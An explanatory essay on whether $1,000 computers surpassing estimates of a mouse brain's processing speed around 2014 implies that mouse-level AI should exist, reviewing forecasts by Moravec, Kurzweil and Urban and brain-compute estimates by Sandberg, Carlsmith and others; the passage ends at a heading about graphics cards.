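# Does computing power beyond a mouse brain's mean that mouse-level AI should exist?

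## The claim about $1,000 computers and the mouse brain

Since the 1970s, some engineers and writers have tried to forecast artificial intelligence by comparing the speed of computers with the speed of brains. They estimate how many elementary calculations a brain performs each second, then use the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine that fast will be affordable. The best-known forecasts for the human brain pointed to the 2020s. By the same estimates, a mouse brain performs roughly a thousandth as many calculations, and a $1,000 computer surpassed it around 2014. Yet no machine in 2014 behaved like a mouse. How surprising that is depends on whether machine intelligence is limited mainly by computing power or by algorithms, data or bodies.

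### Counting operations

An operation here is one elementary calculation, such as adding two numbers. Older writers count in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Newer ones count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and write FLOP/s for the number done each second. The units do not match exactly, so Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, converted between them with a rule of thumb fitted to real computers. It says that speed in millions of FLOP/s is about 2.3 times the MIPS figure raised to the power 0.89. By that rule, 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) is about 30 trillion FLOP/s. Treating an instruction and a FLOP as the same thing therefore introduces an error of about a factor of three, which is small compared with the differences between brain estimates, which span several factors of ten.

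The unit that matters most in the brain is the synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell influences another and whose strength can change with learning. Artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on nerve tissue, instead have parameters, adjustable numbers that people often compare with synapses. Training a network means searching once for good values of those numbers, and running it means using the finished network. Training usually takes far more compute, or total calculation, than running, so a computer fast enough to run a mouse-sized network may be much too slow to train one. A mouse learns and acts with the same brain, without this division between training and running.

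### Where the claim comes from

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) drew the two charts that most later versions are based on. The first shows the MIPS that $1,000 bought for 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. The curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was faster than steady exponential growth, and by the late 1990s performance was doubling about every year. The second chart compares animals and machines by speed and memory. It puts a 100-MIPS robot level with a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons. Moravec estimated the human brain at 100 million MIPS by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs. In 1999 he put the mouse at 100,000 MIPS.

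Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together, not for simulating every neuron. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. A computer that reaches this figure could therefore run a mouse-level program if somebody had one that efficient.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, made a similar chart from 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a formula fitted to such data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

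S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Kurzweil took the human brain to do 10^16 calculations per second, a speed that the formula says $1,000 will buy around 2023. He gave no date for the mouse there, but if a mouse brain does a thousandth as much, 10^13, the formula gives 2013. Kurzweil also had a stricter figure, 10^19, for a simulation that keeps the important details of every neuron and connection. A thousandth of that gives 2023 for the mouse. With Moravec's 100,000 MIPS, the same curve gives 2006. The crossing, the year in which $1,000 first buys more operations per second than a mouse brain is estimated to perform, can therefore shift by 17 years even if the assumptions about computer prices stay the same.

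Tim Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, brought the mouse comparison to a mass audience. He published the essay on his website, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015. In the English text, as reprinted in ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命*, Urban used Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the human brain and reported that $1,000 now bought about 10 trillion. He wrote that such computers were "now beating the mouse brain" and were at about a thousandth of human level, up from a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995. At that pace, he wrote, an affordable computer would rival the human brain by 2025. Ryan, in *the ai revolution link*, reported that the first part of the essay had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought the two parts were probably among the most-read introductions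 to the subject since Kurzweil's book.

The blog post *Singularity missed* (2024) questions whether brains and computers belong on one curve at all. It says people rarely discuss this and instead argue about whether the animal labels should move a little to the left or right. It puts the original predictions at least 23 years late, counting from when Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy insect-level capability.

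### The inference in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning that leads from the chart to a puzzle about mice runs as follows.

1. A mouse brain performs N operations per second.
2. $1,000 buys a computer that performs more than N operations per second.
3. Once hardware of that power is cheap, machines with comparable behaviour follow, at once or soon.
4. So mouse-level AI should exist.

Urban did not argue that computing power beyond a mouse brain's means mouse-level AI should exist. He wrote that raw power alone does not make a computer generally intelligent, and he spent the next part of his essay on where the intelligence might come from. Moravec came much closer to that argument, because he held that AI performance improves about as fast as researchers' computers do.

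"Comparable behaviour" needs defining, because a mouse does many things that people rarely think of as intelligence. It runs, climbs and squeezes through gaps over ground it has never seen. It finds food in the dark by smell and whisker, remembers where the food was, and learns to avoid a food that made it ill. It runs for shelter when a dark shape looms overhead. It builds a nest from whatever it finds, tells other mice apart by scent, courts, fights and raises young. A single brain does all of this, and much of the learning takes only a few experiences. Mouse-level AI therefore means a machine that can do the range of things a mouse does, including learning and coping in unfamiliar places, so a program that beats a mouse at only one of them does not qualify.

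### Why hardware might be enough

Moravec's argument that behaviour would follow from hardware was mainly historical. In thirty years of computer vision, he wrote, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text also improved with computing power. At 10 MIPS they relied on detectors that programmers had built by hand for the parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On his account, more power not only sped up the old programs but also made learning practical, which replaced hand-coding that had overwhelmed the programmers.

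He also attributed AI's long disappointment to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, the field bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, until in 1990 a low-end $1,000 personal computer supplied the 1 MIPS that had once cost millions of dollars. If 1 MIPS barely matches an insect's computing power, insect-level results are about what one should expect from those thirty years. After 1990 the power per program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country and find their way down office corridors.

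Moravec knew this might be wrong, and in 1999 he described what would count against him. If greater computer power eventually leads to human-level abilities, robots should match one animal after another as processing rates rise. If it does not, people will someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lack after they have enough power to match the whole brain. Researchers would then have to isolate some fundamental ability that brains have and computers do not. He saw no evidence of one at the time. His comparison with insects looked encouraging, because the robots of the day behaved rather like insects on simple tasks and got lost in similar ways, as an ant does when its scent trail breaks.

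Moravec's test is fair, and the mouse is an obvious case for it, but the conclusion he would draw from failure is too strong. A sufficiently powerful computer may lack a skill because it lacks something brains have, or because nobody has yet written or trained a program that would produce the skill on the same machine. The second explanation seems much more likely. Moravec also gave no time limit, and failure would mean a lot after thirty years of sufficient computing power but little after one.

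### McCarthy and Hanson

Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", also believed that the right program was missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and joked that the missing theory would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy (2007) still held this view decades later, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a primer for laypeople, that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-thousandth of what Moravec estimated for a mouse.

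McCarthy argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. For example, chess programs had reached grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions, and he concluded that people still did not know how human players manage with so few. On this view, it is not surprising that computers passed the mouse brain's computing power without mouse-level AI appearing. The view explains less well why robots that had been stuck for decades improved in the 1990s, soon after their computers did.

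Muehlhauser took a position between the two. He pointed out that brain-sized computing power is not strictly necessary, because a well-designed program might need far less than a brain uses. But with more power available, a less efficient design can work. If so, the insight a builder needs falls steadily as hardware gets cheaper, and there is no single threshold at N.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, challenged Moravec's historical evidence, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought processing power limited progress there. They had worked instead in fields where they thought a program's knowledge limited its performance, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge that had to be encoded. If they were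 right, Moravec's examples would show only that faster hardware helps where processing power is the limit, and there was no particular reason to expect ability in the knowledge-limited fields to keep pace with hardware.

Moravec answered that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from only the conscious surface of thought. Most human competence is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that progress in acquiring that knowledge might not follow progress in hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would become prominent if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but he still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998.

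Hanson had also asked whose computer was supposed to determine the field's rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each earn $100,000 a year and have a 100-MIPS workstation that also costs $100,000. If the price of computing halves every year, the workstation reaches 100 million MIPS, his human figure, in year 20. If seven-eighths of the researchers were fired and the savings spent on hardware, the rest would have that power in year 17. Ten people, each with a $10 million machine, would have it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Much of the work depends on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson thought this was the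 start of a model, which still had to specify how many trials success takes and how much each one costs.

The exchange clarifies why the claim specifies a $1,000 computer. By Moravec's own figures, the largest supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, already had more than ten times the power of a mouse brain, yet nobody had used them to build mouse-level AI. He did not count this against his view, because AI researchers hardly ever got to use such machines. Even when they did, rated speed could mislead. He spent part of 1992 trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, while the workstation on his desk did 20. He thought progress depended on power that thousands of people can use every day, for years, to try things that mostly fail. That supports predicting that mouse-level AI will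 come soon after $1,000 computers reach the required power, rather than at once, with the delay depending on how many people are trying.

Hanson's objection applies less strongly to mouse-level AI than to human-level AI. A mouse knows no chemistry and has learned nothing from reading. It is good at seeing, smelling, moving and finding its way, which are close to the abilities Moravec drew his successes from. A mouse does have some knowledge, partly inherited and partly learned in its short life, and a machine has to get the equivalent from somewhere. But if cheap hardware is nearly sufficient to match any animal's abilities, it should be nearly sufficient to match a mouse's. Failure to match a mouse would therefore damage Moravec's view more than failure at, say, legal reasoning.

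### What an uneventful crossing would rule out

In April 2015 Grace considered whether human-level hardware would bring human-level AI. At one extreme, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI arrives almost as soon as someone has enough hardware and makes a modest effort. At the other, the brain relies on major algorithmic ideas that nobody has discovered, and no realistic amount of hardware makes up for not knowing them. Most possibilities lie between, with hardware and software both helping. Since nobody knows which possibility is true, human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when human-level hardware does. If it doesn't, that rules out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, gives some reason to doubt similar views, such as that hardware is pretty important, and is a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer than previously thought.

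An example with invented numbers shows how this works for the mouse. Suppose that in 2014 someone gave equal credence to the views that hardware is nearly everything, that it matters a good deal, and that it hardly matters. Suppose also that the chance of mouse-level AI within ten years of $1,000 computers passing the mouse brain's computing power is 90% on the first view, 30% on the second and 5% on the third. If ten years pass without mouse-level AI, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence, lowers credence in the first view from 33% to about 6%. Credence in the second rises to 40%, and credence in the third rises to 54%. The lack of mouse-level AI therefore counts heavily against the strongest view but not against many weaker ones, including several on which more hardware is still the best thing to buy.

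It is debatable when the ten years should start. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Grace thought someone would build a human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, roughly the value of a machine that does a $50-an-hour job for three years. She estimated that prices fall tenfold about every four years, which puts her threshold about twelve years before his. A $1 million budget is not unusual for a laboratory, so by her standard researchers could have afforded a mouse brain's worth of computing in the early 2000s, and mouse-level AI has been absent for longer than the $1,000 figure suggests. But some of this absence may come from a lack of customers. The AI Impacts post *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* gives a clear commercial sign for the human case. If human-level hardware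 were enough, AI should be replacing well-paid people once that hardware cost $100 an hour. Mouse-level AI has no equivalent sign, because mice don't do paid work that it could take over.

The larger difficulty is that Grace's reasoning applies only to someone who is sure the crossing has happened. In 2015 she could not be sure of that for humans. The estimates she collected put the price of human-level hardware between $3 and $1 trillion an hour, and the dates when it would become affordable were spread over half a century. If a mouse needs a thousandth as much computing, the price for a mouse ranged from less than a cent to $1 billion an hour. The crossing had happened some time earlier if the low estimate was right, but if the high one was right, it had not happened yet and so could not be called uneventful.

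## Estimates of how much processing a mouse brain does

Nobody can measure how many operations a mouse brain performs per second, because a brain does not carry out countable instructions or arithmetic. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, or to imitate how the brain does it. They have mostly made such estimates for people, so a mouse figure usually comes from dividing a human figure by the ratio of the two brains' sizes. The result can vary by a factor of more than a billion depending on the estimation method, but only by a factor of about two depending on the ratio used.

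### Neurons and grams

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that an adult mouse brain has 63 to 70 million neurons and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Brain tissue is slightly denser than water, so a brain of that size weighs between 0.4 and 0.5 grams.

The number of neurons depends on the strain of mouse. In *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*, Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues (2018) found 50.5 million neurons in C57BL/6, a common laboratory strain. They ground the brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei, counted a sample under a microscope and scaled the count up to the whole brain. The same method gives about 70 million neurons in Swiss mice. This 30% difference is much smaller than the other uncertainties, and the calculations below use 70 million.

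A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, about 1,400 times as many as a mouse brain, but is about 3,000 times as large. Mouse neurons are therefore packed about twice as tightly, so scaling down an estimate of human brain processing by neuron count gives a mouse estimate about twice as high as scaling it down by size.

### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec based his estimate on the human retina because engineers had written programs that did something similar. A layer of circuitry in front of the eye's light sensors detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. By his count, an efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the circuitry would take about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams, which works out to 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue.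 In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) applied this figure to the whole brain, which he called "a risky extrapolation". For a mouse, it gives 20,000 to 25,000 MIPS, or about 2×10^10 FLOP/s by Grace's conversion rule.

Moravec's method gives 20,000 MIPS for a mouse brain, but he published higher figures of 100,000 MIPS in 1999 and 300,000 in 2003. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, these would correspond to brains of 2 grams, about the weight of a rat's, and 6 grams, far heavier than any mouse's. Moravec derived neither figure. He used "mouselike" to label a future generation of robots that people could train, and between the two articles he also doubled the figure for the "lizardlike" generation before it. The labels seem to mark rough stages of robot development.

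Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to using the retina as a yardstick in the same 1998 commentary as Hanson. He wrote that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, so it may not represent the rest of the brain. It also has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so it may compute much more in the same volume.

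Sandberg preferred to compare the retina and the brain by neurons. He gave the retina 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS for a human might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This seems to be a slip, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large. A mouse brain's 70 million neurons are fewer than Sandberg allowed for one human retina, so the same method gives a mouse only 700 MIPS. That is probably much too low, because most of the retina's neurons are light sensors, which Moravec had left out of the tissue he weighed.

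Sandberg also made an estimate that did not rely on the retina. He divided the human cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others and that each connection carries 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second. At one instruction per spike, that is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Dividing by 1,400 gives 7 million MIPS for a mouse. But if the estimate starts from the mouse's own 8.6 million cortical neurons, there are only 86,000 columns, and the total is 7,400 MIPS if each connects to 1% of the others, or 740,000 if each connects to all of them. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of columns, so dividing a human figure can give a badly wrong estimate for a mouse. The assumed 100 spikes per second is also far above the averages neuroscientists now use.

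In reply, Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended scaling by mass on the grounds that evolution can produce either two small neurons or one twice as large from the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximise useful computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. His estimate could be too high if the retina does more computation for its size than average because vision is so important, or too low if the rest of the brain does more because it does not have to be thin and transparent. He also rejected Sandberg's counting of spikes, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

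*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, a study of a group of mammals that includes elephants, reports that volume is a misleading guide to cell numbers because the relation between a brain structure's mass and its number of neurons differs between mammalian orders. Mice and humans belong to different orders. *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, a study of 19 Swiss mice, found that individuals with more cells had smaller cells on average. This fits the trade-off Moravec described, but it does not show whether a mouse with more and smaller neurons computes as much as one with fewer and larger ones.

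The more serious weakness is that the method assumes the retina does less than it actually does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviewed this and other methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A summary of that work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), explains that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling these figures up to a human brain and back down to a mouse brain by neuron count gives 7×10^12 to 7×10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers, partly because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task needs.

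### Counting signals at synapses

Another method counts the signals that neurons send. When a neuron fires, a spike travels down its branching output fibre and arrives at all the synapses it makes on other neurons. The estimate is then a product:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Nobody knows any of the three numbers well for a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that reliable counts of a whole brain's synapses were still hard to obtain. The largest mapping projects they described aim to cover 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, so any total must be extrapolated. Carlsmith used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for a human, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. With the same number per neuron, a mouse would have 7×10^10 to 7×10^11. Assuming instead that a mouse brain has as many synapses per cubic millimetre as a human brain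 gives about half that.

The firing rate is just as uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that studies of energy use in rodent cortex assume an average of 4 spikes per second, a value taken from rat recordings in which population averages ranged from 1.5 to 4. Carlsmith thought 0.1 to 1 more plausible for a human brain. Direct measurement cannot yet resolve the uncertainty, because microscopes can follow about a million mouse cortical neurons at once only by tracking calcium levels, which change too slowly to reveal every spike.

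A spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Adding that amount to a running total takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs in case the real effect is more complicated, for example because it depends on which other spikes have just arrived nearby.

Multiplying the number of synapses by spikes per second and FLOP per spike gives 7×10^10 × 0.1 × 1 = 7×10^9 FLOP/s with the lowest values. The highest values give 7×10^11 × 4 × 100 = 2.8×10^14, which is 40,000 times as much. Middling values, such as 2×10^11 synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike, give 2×10^12. Carlsmith also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. Across 70 million neurons this adds between 7×10^9 and 7×10^13, so the full range is about 10^10 to 3.5×10^14 FLOP/s.

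### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked what speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. He compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. By studying the existing bridge, a builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but would not learn the smallest number needed. Likewise, Carlsmith estimated speeds that would be enough, and a more efficient design might need much less.

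His preferred method, the mechanistic one, adds up the arithmetic needed to reproduce the brain's signalling in enough detail to replicate what it can do. The spike-counting calculation above is its main component. He also included learning, which he thought would probably need no more computation than ordinary signalling because many of the changes involved are slow. Chemical signals that spread between cells, electric fields, and cells other than neurons may also matter to behaviour, but he judged them slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than spikes, and so unlikely to account for most of the computation. He estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain.

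The functional method takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applied it to the visual cortex as well as the retina. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures a second, about the human rate, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He assumed that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that fully human performance would need 100 times as much computation. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a human, or 7×10^11 to 7×10^12 for a mouse. Carlsmith called his values for the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up", and other choices gave human estimates from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

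The limit method uses physics to estimate the most processing a brain could do. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer doing such arithmetic on the human brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. If a mouse's neurons use as much energy each as a person's, the limit for a mouse is about 5×10^18 FLOP/s. These figures are not strict upper bounds on the computing speed needed to match a brain, because the brain may not use operations that resemble FLOPs, and a machine can in theory compute while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thought the speed needed was unlikely to exceed the limit, as did several of the experts he consulted.

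His communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information about, and he did not examine it in detail.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Scaling by neuron count gives a best guess of 7×10^11 FLOP/s for a mouse and a mechanistic range of 7×10^9 to 7×10^13. Scaling by brain size gives a best guess of about 3×10^11. Carlsmith did not do this scaling, which assumes that a mouse neuron contributes about as much as a human one. If each human neuron does more, the mouse figure should be lower.

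### Copying a neuron and replacing it

The highest estimates are of the computing power needed to imitate the brain's mechanism. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the internal causes of that behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the roadmap's estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the emulation must include. Scaled down by neuron count, the range for a mouse brain is 7×10^11 to 7×10^26 FLOP/s.

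Simulating neurons in more detail takes much more computation. In one of the simplest models, a neuron is a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or 3×10^11 to 3×10^12 FLOP/s for all the neurons of a mouse. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow charged particles flowing through channels in the cell's membrane, need from a few hundred to over a thousand FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or up to about 10^14 FLOP/s for all the neurons. Dividing each neuron into five connected compartments multiplies the computation by about five. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation that even the best machines cover only a few microseconds, while the channels take milliseconds or longer to operate.

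Synapses usually take even more computation to simulate, and the amount depends heavily on how the program is written. A conventional simulation updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. For 2×10^11 synapses, this means 2×10^15 updates a second, or 2×10^15 to 2×10^16 FLOP/s at one to ten FLOP each. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that simulating a mouse brain in this way would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If synapses receive one spike a second on average, it makes 10,000 times fewer updates, which lowers N by four orders of magnitude for the same brain.

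The estimates for both kinds of program leave out long-term changes in the synapses. Without these changes, a copied mouse brain could not form new memories, so it would fall short of mouse-level AI even if its neurons fired accurately.

A study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London suggests that simulating even one neuron may take a lot of arithmetic. They used detailed equations for a large neuron of the cerebral cortex to calculate its response to thousands of random inputs, then trained artificial networks to predict that response, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021). A network with one hidden unit was enough for a simple neuron that only adds up its inputs, but the cortical neuron required seven layers of 128 units each. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, combined inputs over tens of milliseconds according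 to where and when each arrived.

Carlsmith noted that a network like this for every neuron could bring the human brain to about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would come to 7×10^17 FLOP/s. This is probably too high, because about 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each, very different from the cell in the study. Counting only neurons in the neocortex gives about 9×10^16 FLOP/s.

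A machine that only has to behave like a mouse may need far less computing power than a copy of a mouse's brain, because a copy has to reproduce every detail of a neuron's response, including details that the rest of the brain averages out or ignores. In the study, the network trained to reproduce a cell's input and output ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations describing the cell's physics. There is no reason to rule out further savings from a program that reproduces what a thousand neurons jointly do, instead of imitating each one.

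Human arithmetic is a more extreme case. Moravec pointed out that people doing sums by hand use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If the same brain were made of 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer. A faithful copy of the neurons would use an enormous number of operations to do arithmetic slowly. Presumably much less processing is wasted when a mouse finds its way home, because brains have been evolving to perceive and move for hundreds of millions of years, but nobody knows how much less.

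The best argument for taking the high estimates seriously is that neuroscientists cannot yet say which details a brain could do without, and some that look like noise in a short recording may turn out to matter for learning. Carlsmith listed several reasons why his range might be too low, including computation in the dendrites and the possibility that evolution found efficient tricks that work poorly on digital computers. His reasons why it might be too high included noise and redundancy among neurons, and the fact that the mechanistic method, when applied to an ordinary computer, can overestimate what the computer does. He found the reasons for lower numbers more convincing. That seems right for mouse-level AI, which concerns behaviour. The computing power for an exact copy is better treated as what might be needed if every shortcut fails.

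### Memory and communication

A computer can do arithmetic fast enough for a program and still be unable to run it because it can't store the numbers or move them fast enough. Carlsmith assumed that memory and other resources were adequate, and he warned that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

In 1998 Sandberg estimated, based on experience with neural models, that about one byte of memory is needed per synapse, or 70 to 700 gigabytes for a mouse. The lowest storage figure in his later roadmap with Bostrom, 5×10^15 bits for a human, gives 440 gigabytes for a mouse when scaled by neuron count. A program that reads 2×10^11 one-byte values ten times a second must also fetch 2 terabytes a second from memory, although its arithmetic might require only a few trillion FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that memory capacity and the links between chips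 now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw processing power does.

Brain processing can also be measured by communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network of points and is scored on the number of links it follows each second. A brain can't run this benchmark, but its score can be estimated by treating each synapse as a link and each spike passing through it as one traversal. The estimate is the number of synapses times the firing rate, so it doesn't require an assumption about how much arithmetic a spike is worth. With 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the estimate for a human brain is 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The same assumptions give 1.3×10^10 to 4.5×10^11 TEPS for a mouse brain.

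The fastest computer in the November 2014 ranking scored 2.3×10^13 TEPS, at least 50 times the mouse's figure. AI Impacts took a billion TEPS to cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching a mouse would have cost between $3 and $120 an hour. A $1,000 computer used continuously for three years costs about four cents an hour, so on this measure cheap hardware of the time was still well short of a mouse. The comparison probably underestimates the cheap computer, because the prices come from supercomputers, which need expensive connections between thousands of processors that a single machine does not need. It also assumes that following a link carries as much information as a spike, and that differences in how the two networks are wired do not matter much, although a neuron has thousands of connections and a point in the benchmark has about 32.

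Converting estimates of communication into FLOP/s brings back much of the uncertainty. Carlsmith reported that eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. At that ratio, a mouse brain would correspond to about 7×10^12 to 2×10^14 FLOP/s. But he also cited a rough comparison by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, in which the human brain communicates no better than one $10,000 GPU from 2020. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for a human brain and 7×10^10 or less for a mouse brain.

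### The estimates together

A sensible central estimate of the computing power a machine needs to act like a mouse is about 10^12 FLOP/s, though anything from 10^10 to 10^14 is quite plausible. Urban reported that $1,000 bought 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second, which is above the central estimate but within the range. The claim that such a computer beat a mouse brain was therefore probably true of arithmetic, though there is a substantial chance that it was wrong. The claim was much less secure for memory and communication, and false for most kinds of detailed simulation of a mouse's neurons. The table gives the figures for a mouse, with human estimates scaled by neuron count unless otherwise noted.

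| Basis of the estimate | Mouse, FLOP/s | What the computer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Retina and vision programs, scaled by mass (Moravec) | 2×10^10 | Match function |
| Moravec's printed "mouselike" figures, 1999 and 2003 | 6×10^10 and 2×10^11 | Match function |
| Synapse and neuron counts, low to high | 10^10 to 3.5×10^14 | Reproduce signalling |
| Best guess for a human (Carlsmith) | 7×10^11 | Match function |
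| The same best guess, scaled by size | 3×10^11 | Match function |
| Mechanistic range (Carlsmith) | 7×10^9 to 7×10^13 | Reproduce signalling |
| Visual cortex and image recognition (Carlsmith) | 7×10^9 to 2×10^14 | Match function |
| Kurzweil's 10^16 for a human, divided by 1,000 | 10^13 | Match function |
| Communication, at supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS | 7×10^12 to 2×10^14 | Match communication |
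| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 7×10^12 to 7×10^16 | Reproduce signalling |
| Every synapse updated each tenth of a millisecond | 2×10^15 to 2×10^16 | Copy mechanism |
| Kurzweil's 10^19 for a detailed human simulation, divided by 1,000 | 10^16 | Copy mechanism |
| A deep network for every neuron | 7×10^17 | Copy mechanism |
| Energy limit from Landauer's principle | 5×10^18 | Approximate ceiling |
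| Sandberg and Bostrom's full range | 7×10^11 to 7×10^26 | Copy mechanism, from coarse to extremely fine detail |

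## What $1,000 of computing has bought since 2014

Whether a $1,000 computer had passed the mouse brain by 2015 also depends on how much computing $1,000 bought, and estimates of that differed. Urban's figure was 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, put the price of a billion FLOP/s at about $3, so $1,000 bought about 3.3×10^11 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of Urban's figure. She read 2.3 million MIPS off Moravec's chart for the same year, or about 10^12 FLOP/s. If matching a mouse brain takes 10^12 FLOP/s, $1,000 bought ten times the computing needed by Urban's figure, just enough by Moravec's and a third of it by Grace's.

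### One graphics card, several speeds

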